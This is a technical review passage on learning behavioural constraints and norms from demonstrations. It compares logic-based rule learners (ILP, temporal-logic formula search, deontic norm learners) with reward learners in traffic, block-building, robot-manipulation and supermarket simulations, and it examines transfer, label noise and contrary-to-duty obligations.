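| Both | 0 | 0 |

The rules clearly helped during training, and agents that had them also needed fewer practice runs. The zero violations after training are weaker evidence of the rules' effect. An agent with rules only from the priority junction had no rule about red lights, yet it still broke no rules after training. It presumably learned to stop from the penalty that the researchers attached to each violation, so its result came partly from practice on the new map.

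People also had to redefine the predicates for the new map. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists the definitions for each map. For example, a car is on the north road if it is in column 3 above row 3 on the original maps, or in column 6 above row 4 on the new one. The same redefinition would have let a learned reward transfer too, if it consisted of penalties for leaving the road and for entering on red. Since the only baseline was an agent without rules, the test shows that learned rules can help on a new map, but not that they transfer better than learned rewards.

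Some of the rules were also less general than they look. Nobody drove west at the priority junction, so the program learned "never go west" there, which is the same kind of mistake as "never use the right door". At the junction with lights, where traffic runs both ways, this rule would forbid legal driving.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare constraints with rewards more directly in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that already knows the task reward and can explain the experts' detours by inferring either a constraint or a correction to the reward. They prove that learning the correction takes fewer samples but may not keep the agent safe in a new environment, a problem that transferring the constraint can largely avoid. Their experiments in several environments agree with the theory.

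A reward correction can fail like the penalty in the wet-floor example, which was large enough for one building but not for the next. Yue and colleagues' result supports keeping constraints separate from the reward, but it doesn't depend on writing them in logic.

### The pothole

Strict rules cause trouble when there is a good reason to break them. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues) gives the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. Its method learns both hard constraints and soft ones, which an agent may break for a penalty. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) does something similar with logical rules.

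Symplex runs the same loop, with a neural network that learns to drive by trial and error and an ILP program that accepts feedback from people. In a traffic simulation, it learned these two rules among others:

invalid(A) :- at(A, B, C), go(A, D), move(B, C, D, E, F), ¬onRoad(E, F)

invalid(A) :- at(A, B, C), go(A, D), atJunction(B, C, D), traffic_light(A, red)

A is a state-action pair. The "stay on the road" rule makes A invalid if the car is at (B, C) and moving in direction D would take it to (E, F), which is not on the road. The "stop at red" rule makes A invalid if the car would enter a junction in direction D while the light is red.

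For a car that starts on the road, these two rules have the same effect as Baert and colleagues' 13. Two are enough because the variable D stands for any direction. Baert and colleagues' settings allowed only named directions in rules about movement, so their program needed a separate red-light rule for each road.

Deane and Ray then moved to a larger, 10×10 grid with a pothole in the road. In new demonstrations, experts left the road, drove round the pothole and returned. An agent with a hard rule against leaving the road can't do this, so it never reaches its goal. Symplex instead turns each rule into a penalty in the agent's reward and gives newer rules larger penalties. It learned a rule against driving into the pothole, and because the penalty for leaving the road was smaller, the agent drove round the pothole.

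As printed, the pothole rule allows a car in front of the pothole to move only in one direction, D, so the rule works only if D leads around the pothole, not into it.

The exception depends on the sizes of the penalties. Suppose the penalty is 5 for each move on the verge, 20 for entering the pothole and 1 for every step. Going round takes three moves on the verge and two extra steps, a total penalty of 17, so the car goes round. If parked cars lengthen the detour to five moves on the verge, the verge penalties alone come to 25 and the car drives into the pothole. The same car will also cut across the verge when there is no pothole, if one move on the grass saves it eight steps. The experts left the road only because of the pothole, but a car that follows these penalties will leave it for any sufficiently large benefit.

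A rule with a written exception, such as "stay on the road unless there is a pothole ahead", would avoid this problem and express the exception in logic rather than in numbers. Deane and Ray suggest that a person could steer the ILP program towards such a rule by rejecting the simpler one or supplying a telling example.

Giving newer rules larger penalties also assumes that rules learned later matter more. If a car learned to avoid potholes on a badly maintained road and only later learned to stay off the verge, it would wrongly prioritize staying off the verge over avoiding potholes.

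The pothole case is a brief illustration and does not measure how well the rules transfer. The learner received new demonstrations for the larger grid, so that case shows it adapting to new evidence more than it shows a rule transferring unaided. In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a longer paper on the same approach, Deane and Ray report that the approach learned hard constraints in simulated traffic more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, adds experiments with the game Pacman, in which agents with learned rules complied about as well as agents with handwritten rules in earlier work.

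### Towers taller than any in the demonstrations

Borys and Stepanova (2026) ran a more demanding test of transfer in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*. A simulated robot had to build towers on a 3×3 grid, with stone at the bottom, then brick, then glass, then wood. One tower had to stand on the centre cell and the others on permitted cells next to it. Colour and shape didn't matter, and some blocks were distractors that did not belong in any tower.

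An ILP program called Popper learned three predicates, one after another. They described which material belongs at each level, which lists of blocks form a tower, and which sites are allowed. Popper could use each learned predicate in the next definition. In simplified notation, it defined a tower with two rules:

tower([Block], Z) :- belongs(Block, Z)

tower([Block | Rest], Z) :- belongs(Block, Z), tower(Rest, Z + 1)

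Here [Block | Rest] is a list with a first block followed by the remaining ones. Under the shorter rule, a single block is a tower starting at level Z if its material belongs at that level. Under the longer rule, a list of blocks is a tower starting at level Z if its first block belongs there and the remaining blocks form a tower starting at the next level up. The longer rule is recursive, meaning it refers to itself.

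To check a stack of stone, brick, glass and wood, the program confirms that stone belongs at level 1, then tests whether brick, glass and wood form a tower starting at level 2. In total, it applies the recursive rule three times and then the single-block rule once. A tower of three needs the recursive rule only twice, but the program can apply it any number of times. Separate rules for towers of two and three blocks would have fitted the demonstrations just as well but rejected every tower of four.

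The training towers had two or three blocks. In the test tasks, the robot had to build towers of two, three and four blocks from blocks it had never seen. These tasks also blocked the sites used in training and opened sites that had been blocked. The material rule worked for the new blocks because it refers to a block's material rather than its identity, and the site rule worked for the new sites because it describes them by their position relative to the centre cell.

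The robot needed 243 examples on average to complete every test task and learn rules logically equivalent to the true ones. Of these, 166 were for the recursive definition of a tower. When the researchers picked the examples by hand, 77 were enough. These figures count an example separately for each predicate, so the number of different demonstrations could be much lower. Learning all the rules and planning took a few seconds per task.

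This is transfer to new objects, new sites and a larger version of the task, but people supplied much of what made it possible. They chose the predicates, the three learning targets and their order, and the kinds of rule Popper could learn for each target. They also wrote the overall goal and the code that links positions on the grid to predicates.

No training example showed where wood goes. To demonstrate that a learned program can take in a fact from another source, the researchers added the rule that wood belongs at level 4. To use this rule, the robot also needed a definition of a tower that extended to four levels.

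Borys and Stepanova did not compare their system with a reward learner. A reward of 1 for every block whose material matches its level would also extend to towers of four, once someone had specified the level for wood, but a reward attached to particular blocks and cells would not. As with traffic, much of the generalisation comes from describing the world by material and relative position, and a reward function could use the same description.

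### One wrong label

Both ILASP and Popper, as used here, look for rules that fit the examples exactly. In Borys and Stepanova's system, the learned rules H and the background knowledge B must together imply every positive example and no negative one. Each example eliminates every rule inconsistent with it, so the method can learn from few examples, but a wrong example can eliminate the true rule.

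Suppose someone mislabels one correct placement, a red stone cube at the bottom of a tower, as a mistake. Popper can no longer use the rule "stone goes at level 1", because the rule covers a negative example. With five colours and three shapes, Popper could replace it with six narrower rules, one for stone in each of the other four colours and one for each of the other two shapes. These would fit the labels, but they wouldn't cover a stone cube in a new colour. If six rules exceeded the limits on the search, Popper would find no definition. The robot then couldn't build any tower, since every tower starts with stone and the definition of a tower depends on the material rule.

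Such errors would be likely in practice. If each of 243 examples had a 1% chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one error would be about 91%. Borys and Stepanova's labels came from a program that knew the true rules, so they contained no errors. Baert and colleagues note that real drivers tailgate and speed up at amber lights, but they assume that experts never break a rule.

General rules are especially vulnerable to counterexamples because the variables that let them apply in more places also give them more chances to be violated. If one recorded driver enters a junction from the north on red, a learner with a separate red-light rule for each road discards only the rule for the north road. A learner that uses one rule for all directions, as Symplex does, would discard the whole rule if it required an exact fit. The probabilistic learners described earlier avoid this because they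 can still select a formula that nine of ten demonstrations satisfy.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tried an approach that is more tolerant of violations in the recordings. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the states that experts visit. Experts probably avoid the states it reconstructs badly, and a few violations hardly change which states these are. A second network then learned a readable rule that separates the avoided states from the others.

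Baert and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with one forbidden area. When all the experts complied, the area the rule covered overlapped well with the true one, scoring 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. They then mixed in runs by agents that ignored the constraint. The learned rule's upper limit on one coordinate stayed at 10 or 11, but its lower limit on the other was 6.2 when 10% of the runs ignored the constraint, 4.4 at 20% and 13.8 at 30%. The rule therefore changed gradually at first, but at 30% it left much of the forbidden area open. A rule about coordinates also applies to only one map, and they left learning first-order rules in this way to future work.

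## A transfer test of learned temporal-logic constraints

*ILCL*, by Cho, Jang and Park, tests learned rules and learned rewards in the same new environment, which the traffic and block-building experiments did not do. They taught simulated robots four constraints that depend on what happened earlier, changed the surroundings, and compared their formula learner with five methods that learn numerical constraints or rewards. The formulas led to far fewer violations, but the formula learner had other advantages besides its use of logic.

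### Two programs that take turns

ILCL stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. Like the loop behind the traffic rules, it finds profitable behaviour that the experts avoided and forbids it. But it forbids whole courses of behaviour, using a temporal-logic formula, and it needs to know the task reward. Two programs take turns:

1. A genetic search looks for a formula that every expert run satisfies and that as many runs as possible from earlier policies violate.
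2. A reinforcement learner looks for the policy that earns the most task reward while obeying the formula. Runs of this policy join the collection that the next search tries to exclude.

Suppose experts avoid blue regions until they reach a green one. An early formula might ban only red regions. The next policy then takes a shortcut through blue, and the search must produce a formula that excludes the shortcut but allows the experts' runs. In practice, alternating between policies and formulas may not settle on the best formula, so at the end the program keeps the one whose policy best reproduces the experts' actions.

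The scheme comes from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), which used it to learn numerical constraints on single state-action pairs. In one experiment, a simulated robot could pass through the walls of a maze, but experts never did. The learner recovered most of the walls from demonstrations of ten different goals, but when the demonstrations covered only one goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks.

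### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

The formulas are in truncated linear temporal logic, which Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold. For example, "blue > 0.25" means that the robot is more than 0.25 units from the nearest blue region. As in Puranic and colleagues' work, each run then has a robustness score for each formula, with negative scores for violations. A formula's score comes from the scores of its parts:

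| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| ¬φ | Minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two scores |
| G φ | The lowest score of φ at any step |
| F φ | The highest score of φ at any step |
| φ U ψ | For each step, the smaller of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score before it; then the highest of these values |

One of the constraints in the experiments was to avoid red always and blue until reaching green:

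G (red > 0.2) ∧ (blue > 0.25 U green < 0.08)

Take a run of three steps with these distances:

| Step | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The robot comes closest to red at step 2, so the first half scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. It stays clear of blue by 0.15 until it reaches green at step 2 with 0.03 to spare, so the second half scores 0.03. The whole formula scores 0.03, the smaller of the two. The robot's approach to blue at step 3 doesn't lower the score, because the robot has already reached green.

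The score also shows how much measurement error is possible without changing the verdict. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* that a run with a score of 0.03 still satisfies the formula if every measured margin is off by less than 0.03.

### Choosing a formula

The search gives each candidate formula φ a fitness between 0 and 1:

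fitness(φ) = (share of earlier policies' runs that violate φ) × (1 if every expert run satisfies φ, otherwise 0)

Long formulas can fit almost any set of runs, so the search subtracts a penalty for size before choosing which formulas to breed from:

ζ × (average fitness of the population) × (n − 2)²

Here n is the number of operators and comparisons in the formula, and ζ is a fixed weight. If ζ = 0.01 and the average fitness is 0.5, a formula with six parts loses 0.08 and one with eight parts loses 0.18. The longer formula must therefore exclude an extra 10% of the earlier runs to make up the difference.

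The search adapts the genetic algorithm of Nenzi and colleagues. It starts with simple formulas such as "always x > c" and random extensions of them, then recombines and alters them much as Kasenberg and Scheutz's search did. A separate optimiser sets the thresholds. People supply the measurements but no templates, so the search can nest temporal operators freely, unlike Shah and colleagues' learner.

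### Spreading a violation over single steps

The reinforcement learner needs to know which steps to avoid, but a formula judges only complete runs. Cho and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first give each run a cost. A run that satisfies the formula has a cost of 0, and a run that violates it with a robustness score of ρ has a cost of

α + (1 − α) × min(−ρ, Υ)/Υ.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the minimum cost of a violation, and Υ limits the effect of very bad violations. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 1, a run with a score of −0.2 has a cost of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

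They then give each step the average cost of all the stored runs that contain it. If a step occurs in ten stored runs, and four of those are violations with a cost of 0.6, the step has a cost of 0.24. A step into blue before reaching green occurs only in violating runs, so it has the full cost of 0.6. The learner plans in a product MDP, so it treats entering blue before green and after green as different steps.

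This averaging also assigns some cost to harmless steps that often come before a violation. A robot moving through continuous space almost never repeats a step exactly, so a neural network has to average over similar steps instead.

The learner maximises the task reward minus λ times these costs, and raises λ while violations remain too common. This penalises violations of the formula but doesn't guarantee that the policy will satisfy it.

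### Four constraints and what changed

| Task | True constraint | Training | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation A | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 demonstrations of 25 steps | Regions differ in number, size and position; workspace 1.5 times as large; 50 steps |
| Navigation B | Visit red, then green, then blue | 20 demonstrations of 25 steps | The same changes |
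| Wiping | Don't touch the surface before the starting point, then keep pressing hard enough | 100 demonstrations of 50 steps | Wavy surfaces with different frequencies |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Once the peg tilts, keep it touching the hole, and touching the gripper's jaw until it is in | 100 demonstrations of 30 steps, with holes tilted by up to 10° | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° in either direction; 60 steps |

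These are changes in layout and geometry. The measurements kept their meaning throughout, so the experiments didn't test transfer to a new vocabulary or new detectors.

In each new environment, an agent learned a new policy by trial and error under the transferred constraint or reward, with plenty of practice. The test therefore measures whether a transferred constraint or reward can guide new learning. Each navigation task had ten learned constraints and ten new environments, while the other two tasks each had five constraints and four environments.

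Three of the rival methods, ICRL, MTICL and TCL, learn numerical constraints. ICRL is an earlier neural-network version of the constraint-learning loop, and MTICL is the method of Kim and colleagues. TCL comes from *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), by Jang, Song and Park, two of whom also worked on ILCL. TCL learns an overall reward and splits it in two. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it attributes as much of the reward as it can to the task and treats the rest as the constraint.

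The other two baselines, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, divide behaviour into stages and learn from demonstrations without separating the task from the constraint. Hier-AIRL extends the adversarial method that Fu and colleagues used to learn transferable rewards.

### Violations and rewards

A run counted as a violation if it broke the true constraint at any point.

| Task | Violations in training | Violations in new environments |
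|---|---|---|
| Navigation A | ILCL up to 32.5%; Hier-AIRL next | ILCL lowest; all rivals above 85.9% |
| Navigation B | ILCL lowest | ILCL lowest; all rivals above 85.9% |
| Wiping | ILCL lowest; Hier-AIRL 21% | ILCL lowest; Hier-AIRL modest; the other four above 85.9% |
| Peg in hole | ILCL lowest | ILCL 63.3%; all rivals above 85.9% |

Cho and colleagues show the remaining rates only in a bar chart. They describe ILCL's rate in Navigation A as 50.4% lower than Hier-AIRL's, so Hier-AIRL's rate is about 66% if they mean a relative reduction, or about 83% if they mean percentage points.

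With rewards scaled so that the experts scored 1, ILCL's policies earned about as much as the experts in training, and their rewards stayed high in the new environments. ICRL and MTICL also earned high rewards in the wiping and peg tasks, but they did so by ignoring the constraints. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL earned the least in most tasks. Hier-AIRL's roller often got stuck at the starting point on the wavy surfaces, so it could break few rules and still fail at the task.

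Cho and colleagues also transferred the peg constraint from simulation to a real robot arm, using a camera and printed markers to track the gripper, the peg and the hole. For each of three holes, tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°, the arm practised for four hours and then inserted the peg while keeping the required contact. This shows that a constraint learned in simulation can guide a real arm at angles far outside the training range. However, Cho and colleagues reported no success rate for these trials and did not test any rival method in them.

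### Wrong formulas and disobedient policies

A violation in a new environment may occur because the learned formula differs from the true constraint or because the policy breaks the learned formula. To isolate the first cause, Cho and colleagues took one learned formula for each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it in the new environments.

| Task | Runs that broke the true constraint | Reward |
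|---|---|---|
| Navigation A | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation B | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in hole | 11.2% | 0.95 |

In the peg task, the violation rate was 63.3% over all runs but 11.2% among runs that obeyed the learned formula. If this formula was typical, at least 59% of all runs must have broken it, so most of the failures came from the policy learner not obeying the formula. Cho and colleagues also attribute the failures to the learner, which accepts some violations in exchange for reward. They add that the rate looks worse because a single bad step counts as a violation.

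They also point out that the violations were shallow on average, but the peg constraint allows gaps of only 0.0053 and 0.0072 units, so even serious violations measure as small. Among runs that obeyed the learned formula but broke the true one, the average shortfall works out to about 0.0019, or between a quarter and a third of the permitted gap.

Navigation B shows how a formula can be nearly right. These are the true and learned constraints, with slightly different thresholds left out:

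- True: F (red ∧ F (green ∧ F blue))
- Learned: ((F blue) U green) U red

For a robot that starts outside the red regions, the learned formula requires almost the same tour as the true constraint. But a robot that starts inside one satisfies the outer "until" immediately, so the learned formula requires nothing more, while the true constraint still requires visits to green and blue. The size penalty favours this mistake because the learned formula has six parts and the true one has eight.

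The thresholds in the two formulas differ by only 0.001, but the runs that broke the true constraint fell short by about 0.19 on average. The formula's structure is therefore more likely than its thresholds to have caused the violations, though the paper doesn't report how many runs started in a red region.

The learned formula for Navigation A has a similar gap. It puts the ban on red inside the "until", so it allows a robot that starts in a green region to cross red ones. The search may have been unable to avoid this, because the true constraint is written with "and" at the top, and the search's syntax rules, read literally, exclude such formulas.

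A person can find both gaps by reading these formulas, without running a robot, which supports the claim that formulas are easier to check than numerical constraints. But the reader needs some skill with nested "until" operators.

### What the comparison isolates

Memory probably explains much of the difference between ILCL and the other methods. All four constraints depend on history, but ICRL, TCL and MTICL attach costs to single state-action pairs. The navigation state records where the robot is and how far it is from each colour, but not whether it has already reached green, so no cost on such a state can express "avoid blue until green".

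One extra bit of memory would fix this in Navigation A, and a counter from 0 to 3 would fix it in Navigation B. ILCL's policies had this information through the product MDP. Cho and colleagues didn't give it to the numerical learners, so their result, like the consent experiment's, partly compares a learner with memory against learners without it. The hierarchical methods have some memory because they track the current stage, and Hier-AIRL was the strongest rival in Navigation A. In ILCL's favour, it wasn't given in advance what to remember and had to learn that reaching green mattered.

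TCL's performance depends heavily on the choice of constraint. In Jang and colleagues' own tests, its task success in new scenarios was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. In Cho and colleagues' tests, which used constraints that depend on history, it broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs.

The comparison with learned rewards has another problem. ILCL received the true task reward, in training and in every new environment, and had to infer only the constraint. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL had to infer the task as well. They received extra measurements to help with this, but when a roller gets stuck at the starting point, the method seems to have got the task wrong more than the constraint. A fairer baseline would receive the task reward, have the same memory as ILCL, and learn a numerical penalty to add to the reward.

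The true constraints also suited ILCL. Each was a short formula in the logic ILCL searches, with thresholds on measurements that all the methods received, but only ILCL could represent the constraints. A rule such as "spend no more than ten steps near blue in total" would have favoured the numerical learners, which can express it as a cost of 1 per step near blue and a limit of 10. As a formula, it would need many nested operators, and ILCL's size penalty would probably eliminate it.

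None of the methods compared with ILCL learned formulas, so the results don't show whether ILCL's particular search was necessary. The comparison could have included the method from *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which infers signal temporal logic formulas from expert demonstrations.

The experiments therefore support the conclusion that, when a norm depends on history and fits a short formula, and the task reward is known, a learner that searches for formulas can find a constraint that works in new layouts. Learners without the right memory usually fail under these conditions. This conclusion is narrower than the general claim that rules transfer better than rewards.

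### One faulty demonstration

ILCL's fitness function gives a formula a fitness of 0 unless every expert run satisfies it. Suppose 1 of 20 expert runs enters blue before reaching green. The true constraint then has a fitness of 0, even if it excludes every run from the earlier policies. A looser formula that all 20 expert runs satisfy and that excludes 80% of the earlier policies' runs has a fitness of 0.8, so the search ranks it above the true constraint.

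The damage depends on how badly the expert strayed, because the search can adjust its thresholds. If the expert came within 0.24 of a blue region instead of staying 0.25 away, the search can lower the threshold to just under 0.24 and lose very little. If the expert crossed the middle of the region, no positive threshold fits, and the learned formula either drops the ban on blue or adds a strange exception to it.

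More demonstrations make this failure more likely, as with wrong labels in block building. Cho and colleagues used only demonstrations without violations, so their experiments don't show how often the search would recover.

Slow or clumsy experts are less of a problem. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, allows inefficient routes as long as they satisfy the formula. ILCL's fitness function counts only violations, so wasted steps don't affect it either.

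Both methods that ILCL builds on are more tolerant of violations. For a single task, Kim and colleagues require the learner only to be at least as safe as the expert. Their search favours constraints that earlier policies violate more than the expert does. In the example, the true constraint would score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 on this comparison and the looser formula 0.8, so the search would prefer the true constraint. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, their method didn't recover the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

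Nenzi and colleagues average the robustness scores instead of requiring all of them to be positive. Their measure is the average score of the good runs minus that of the bad runs, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Suppose the bad runs average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all 20 good runs score 0.1, the measure is 3. If one of them scores −0.3 instead, the measure falls to about 1.5. However, a formula that many experts break slightly can still do well if the others satisfy it by a wide margin.

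Another approach is to look for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the runs, as Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) do in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*. The chance-corrected score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needs no error limit, since each violation lowers the score.

Allowing a learned formula some errors can weaken a norm, because a shorter and looser formula may also stay within the error limit. Fahim and colleagues set limits between 14% and 25% and corrupted some of the recordings. In one test, the true rule was G ¬x₀, or "x₀ must never happen", but their program returned ¬x₀, which forbids x₀ only at the first step.

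A learner can also miss rare exceptions. If a norm allows robots to cross blue in an emergency, and emergencies occur in 4% of runs, a learner with a 5% limit can leave the exception out. ILCL's strict fitness function would force the search to account for those runs. But neither learner can distinguish permitted crossings from expert mistakes using the runs alone.

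## Obligations, permissions and conflicts between norms

If demonstrators never break a norm, then everything they do must be allowed. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner on this assumption. It sorts the actions in each state into three categories:

| What demonstrators did in a state | How the learner classes the action |
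|---|---|
| They always took the same action | Obligatory |
| Some took this action and some took another | Permitted |
| Nobody took this action | Forbidden |

The learner revises these categories as it watches. If the first shopper it sees in an aisle walks north, walking north becomes obligatory there. If a later shopper turns east at the same place, both moves become permitted. The learner then practises the task by trial and error, but it takes obligatory actions automatically and experiments only where it has seen shoppers act differently.

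### Learning to shop

Scheutz and Little tested the learner in a simulated supermarket of 19 × 23 cells. The simulator recorded violations such as shoplifting, bumping into shelves and standing too close to other shoppers. The first task was to reach the shopping baskets from anywhere in the store. The demonstrator was an agent that had learned the task by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with a penalty for every violation.

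Of the 437 cells, 88 were inaccessible or already at the baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner found a single obligatory action in 278 of the other 349. It had so little left to work out that it completed the task nearly every time from the start of practice. An ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little also ran a standard IRL method, which took about 50 hours.

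These comparisons favor the norm learner. Its demonstrator had already trained for 2,500 episodes, which the comparison with Q-learning leaves out. The IRL method also produced something different, a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and −1 for each step. That reward would work in another store once someone attached the 1,000 to baskets instead of cells, whereas the learned obligations are a list of moves for one store. However, Scheutz and Little mention no penalties for violations in the reward.

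An agent that copies the demonstrator would be a closer baseline, since the norm learner does the same in those 278 cells. Scheutz and Little leave that comparison to future work. The learner's lack of violations also follows from the set-up, because in a deterministic environment an agent that repeats only moves from violation-free demonstrations cannot break a norm.

### How a habit becomes a duty

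The demonstrator had settled on one best move in most cells, and the learner recorded these preferences as obligations. None of the supermarket's norms requires such moves, for example walking north from a particular cell. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one, and a "forbidden" action only a poor one.

More recordings of the same agent do little to correct this, but recordings of different agents can help. Suppose two routes to the baskets are equally acceptable. If ten shoppers each pick a route at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is about 0.2%. If 90% of shoppers prefer the left-hand route, the chance that all ten take it is about 35%, and the learner would then class the other route as forbidden.

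Overly strict rules can leave a robot stuck, as with the rule about laying the fork first. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the robot cannot make the obligatory move, and every other move is still forbidden.

The learner can also be too lenient, because it treats an action as permitted after seeing a single violation. If shoppers break a norm on 1% of their visits to a cell, and the learner sees 100 visits, it has a 63% chance of recording the violation as permitted.

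### From single moves to "eventually have paid"

A second program looks for more general duties. Scheutz and Little gave it two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists. The program finds the locations that both shoppers visited, in order, and checks what changed from each shared location to the next. Both shoppers left the basket stand with a basket, so the program proposed F O has(basket), or "at some point, having a basket is obligatory". In the same way, it proposed duties to have food in the basket, to have paid and to have reached the exit.

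These duties don't mention cells, so they could apply in another store, but they still describe habits rather than norms. The simulator's rule is that nobody may leave with unpaid food. A shopper who changes their mind and leaves with nothing obeys that rule, but breaks the learned duties to put food in the basket and to pay. If the state description had included whether the shopper's money had gone down, the program would also have produced a duty to spend money. A recording of someone who left without buying anything would correct both mistakes.

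Scheutz and Little did not test either kind of rule in a second store. They note that the low-level rules are too closely tied to one layout to transfer easily. They also assume that every action succeeds. If the agent slipped into a cell that no demonstrator had visited, the rules would forbid every action there and give no guidance on getting out. They suggest that the more general duties could help it recover.

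### When a norm is already broken

Plain LTL can leave an agent without guidance in the same way. Suppose a robot has two norms about a staff room: do not enter, and if you do enter, announce yourself. Joined with "and", they become

G ¬inside ∧ G (inside → announce).

Once the robot is inside, the first half of the formula is permanently false, so the whole formula is false whether or not the robot announces itself. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula therefore gives both courses of action a score of zero, and the second norm has no effect in the situation it was meant for.

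The duty to announce is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Such obligations caused trouble in deontic logic long before anyone tried to teach them to robots. The standard example, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, has four sentences:

| In words | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O go |
| It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O (go → tell) |
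| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬go → O ¬tell |
| He does not go | ¬go |

The first two sentences imply O tell, and the last two imply O ¬tell. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so it treats four sensible sentences as a contradiction, as *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) explains. In such logics, a conflict between two obligations can imply that everything is obligatory.

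Writing the second sentence as go → O tell removes the contradiction. But that formula follows from the mere fact that Jones does not go, so it no longer expresses a norm. Other solutions separate the obligations in time, so that Jones ought to tell his neighbours while he can still go and ought not to tell them once he has stayed at home. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) instead writes norms as constraints that other rules can override.

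### Can LTL express a norm at all?

Governatori's case against LTL starts from the fact that people can break an obligation and then make amends. He shows that an obvious LTL encoding of this fails. If G ¬inside represents the prohibition, then breaking it would be G ¬inside ∧ inside, which can never be true, so a duty to make amends that depends on it never arises.

Governatori concedes that he has refuted only one way of translating norms. Someone could instead list all the acceptable runs and write formulas to match them. He considers this pointless because people would have to do all the legal reasoning first, and the formulas would only repeat their conclusions.

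The reply by Alechina and colleagues does rely on people to do that reasoning, but the result is useful. Their three-way division looks like this for the staff room:

| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G ¬inside |
| Weakly compliant | F inside ∧ G (inside → announce) |
| Violating | F (inside ∧ ¬announce) |

A planner that prefers full compliance to weak compliance, and weak compliance to violation, will announce itself once it has entered. This order of preference has to be specified separately from the formulas. These three categories also don't distinguish entering once from entering twenty times.

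Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that each side was right about a different question. No LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory" and be true of exactly the runs that comply. If one did, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory". That is a permission, which no run can violate, so the negation would be true of every run. Any compliant run would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

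So no LTL formula can behave as the operator O does. But a formula such as G (q → p) can still describe the runs that comply with "p is obligatory when q", which is enough for planning with a single norm.

Neufeld and colleagues also automated much of the reasoning that Governatori thought people would have to do. They write the norms in a deontic logic that allows exceptions. Their program uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of propositions would leave an obligation unmet, then produces a formula that bans the combinations that would. With 20 propositions, it has to check about a million combinations.

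Contrary-to-duty obligations cause problems for this method too. A robot in the staff room is breaking a norm whether or not it announces itself, so the program bans being there with or without an announcement. The formula again gives the robot no reason to announce itself.

### Putting a weight on each norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz keep the norms separate instead of joining them in a conjunction. Each norm is a formula with a weight. The agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" separately for each norm, and each suspension adds that norm's weight to the violation cost. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total violation cost.

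This is enough to handle the staff room, although Kasenberg and Scheutz don't discuss contrary-to-duty obligations. If entering has a weight of 10 and failing to announce has a weight of 2, a step inside the room incurs a penalty of 10 with an announcement and 12 without one. The robot therefore still has a reason to announce itself after it has broken the first norm.

Their own example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with up to four norms:

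| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one test, the robot had only the norms about cleaning and damage. It found a puddle that would dry up in three steps but would damage the robot if it vacuumed straight away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, because the room stays dirty for three steps. The penalty for vacuuming at once is 200, so the robot waits.

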